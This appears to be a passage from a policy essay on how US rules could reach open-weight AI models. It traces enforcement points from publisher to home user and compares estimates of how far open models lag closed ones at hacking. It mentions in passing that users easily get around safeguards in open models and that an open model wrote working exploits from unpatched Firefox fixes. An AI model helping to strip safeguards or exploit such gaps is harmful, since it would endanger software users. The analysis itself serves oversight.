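Suppose a private individual in the United States also downloads Kimi K2.5. The table shows where a rule could apply on each path.

| Stage | What a law could require | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes the weights | Safety tests before release | An American regulator has little hold over Moonshot. |
| A website offers the file for download | Removal of models that fail a test | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks can keep offering copies. |
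| Fireworks hosts the model for other businesses | Hosting only of models that a regulator has cleared | Customers could move to a foreign host. |
| Cursor trains the model further and sells the result | Disclosure of the original model, and new tests | Cursor could keep quiet about the original, as it did at launch. |
| The individual rents chips to run a copy | Identity checks by the cloud company | The company may not know which model the customer is running. |
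| The individual runs a copy at home | A ban on having or using the model | No company stands between the user and the model. |

The best companies to enforce a rule against are Fireworks and Cursor, because both are American and have customers to lose. A duty on the host, Fireworks, would not be enough by itself, since Cursor changed the model. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi K2.5. On Epoch's estimate, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. That is well below California's threshold but above the EU's, and the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that adds this much training as the provider of a new model.

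The declaration that Thomas wants from companies offering open-weight models would also rule out any training to "increase dangerous capabilities". Cursor might have struggled to sign that honestly, because it trained Kimi K2.5 to be better at programming, and a model that is better at finding faults in code may also be better at exploiting them. A declaration could work for a company that uses a model unchanged, but a company that retrains a model should have to get it tested again.

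The US government has not yet put such duties on businesses. In November it was considering making them disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Disclosure would help officials find these companies but would not make the models safer. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. That list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, so it is poorly suited to stopping Americans from downloading a model. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excluded open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

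Thomas accepts that a determined individual will always be able to get a foreign model. He argues that rules for businesses are still worthwhile because businesses account for most use and "much of the risk". He is probably right about use, but the claim about risk is more doubtful for catastrophic misuse, since someone planning a cyberattack has a strong reason to avoid a host that checks its customers.

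For now, cost and hardware limit what someone can do with an open-weight model at home. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up to the performance of frontier models within a year. Developers also build safeguards into open models, but The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily get around them.

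### How far behind are open models?

If a law binds only domestic developers of closed models, it affects what the public can do only until an open model catches up. AISI published its first estimate of this delay for hacking in July 2026, and found that the delay had been between six and ten months but had since shrunk. The table compares this estimate with three others.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
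|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | General capability of the best open models | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger than Epoch's four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It concluded that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, though the companies that host open models may worsen their results on private tests. The gap also depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though it was well behind them at hacking.

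If an American law made every closed developer put a new hacking ability behind strict safeguards from January, anyone could still download a model with a similar ability by July or August, on Epoch's October estimate. Software companies would have about half a year to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. That delay is useful, but users also have to receive the fixes in time. In October, Epoch reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

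The length of the lag depends partly on when American companies release their models. If they delay releases, as Anthropic is now doing, open models could catch up with the best public model sooner without improving any faster. But US officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones. To the extent that they do, holding back an American model would also delay the models trained on its output.
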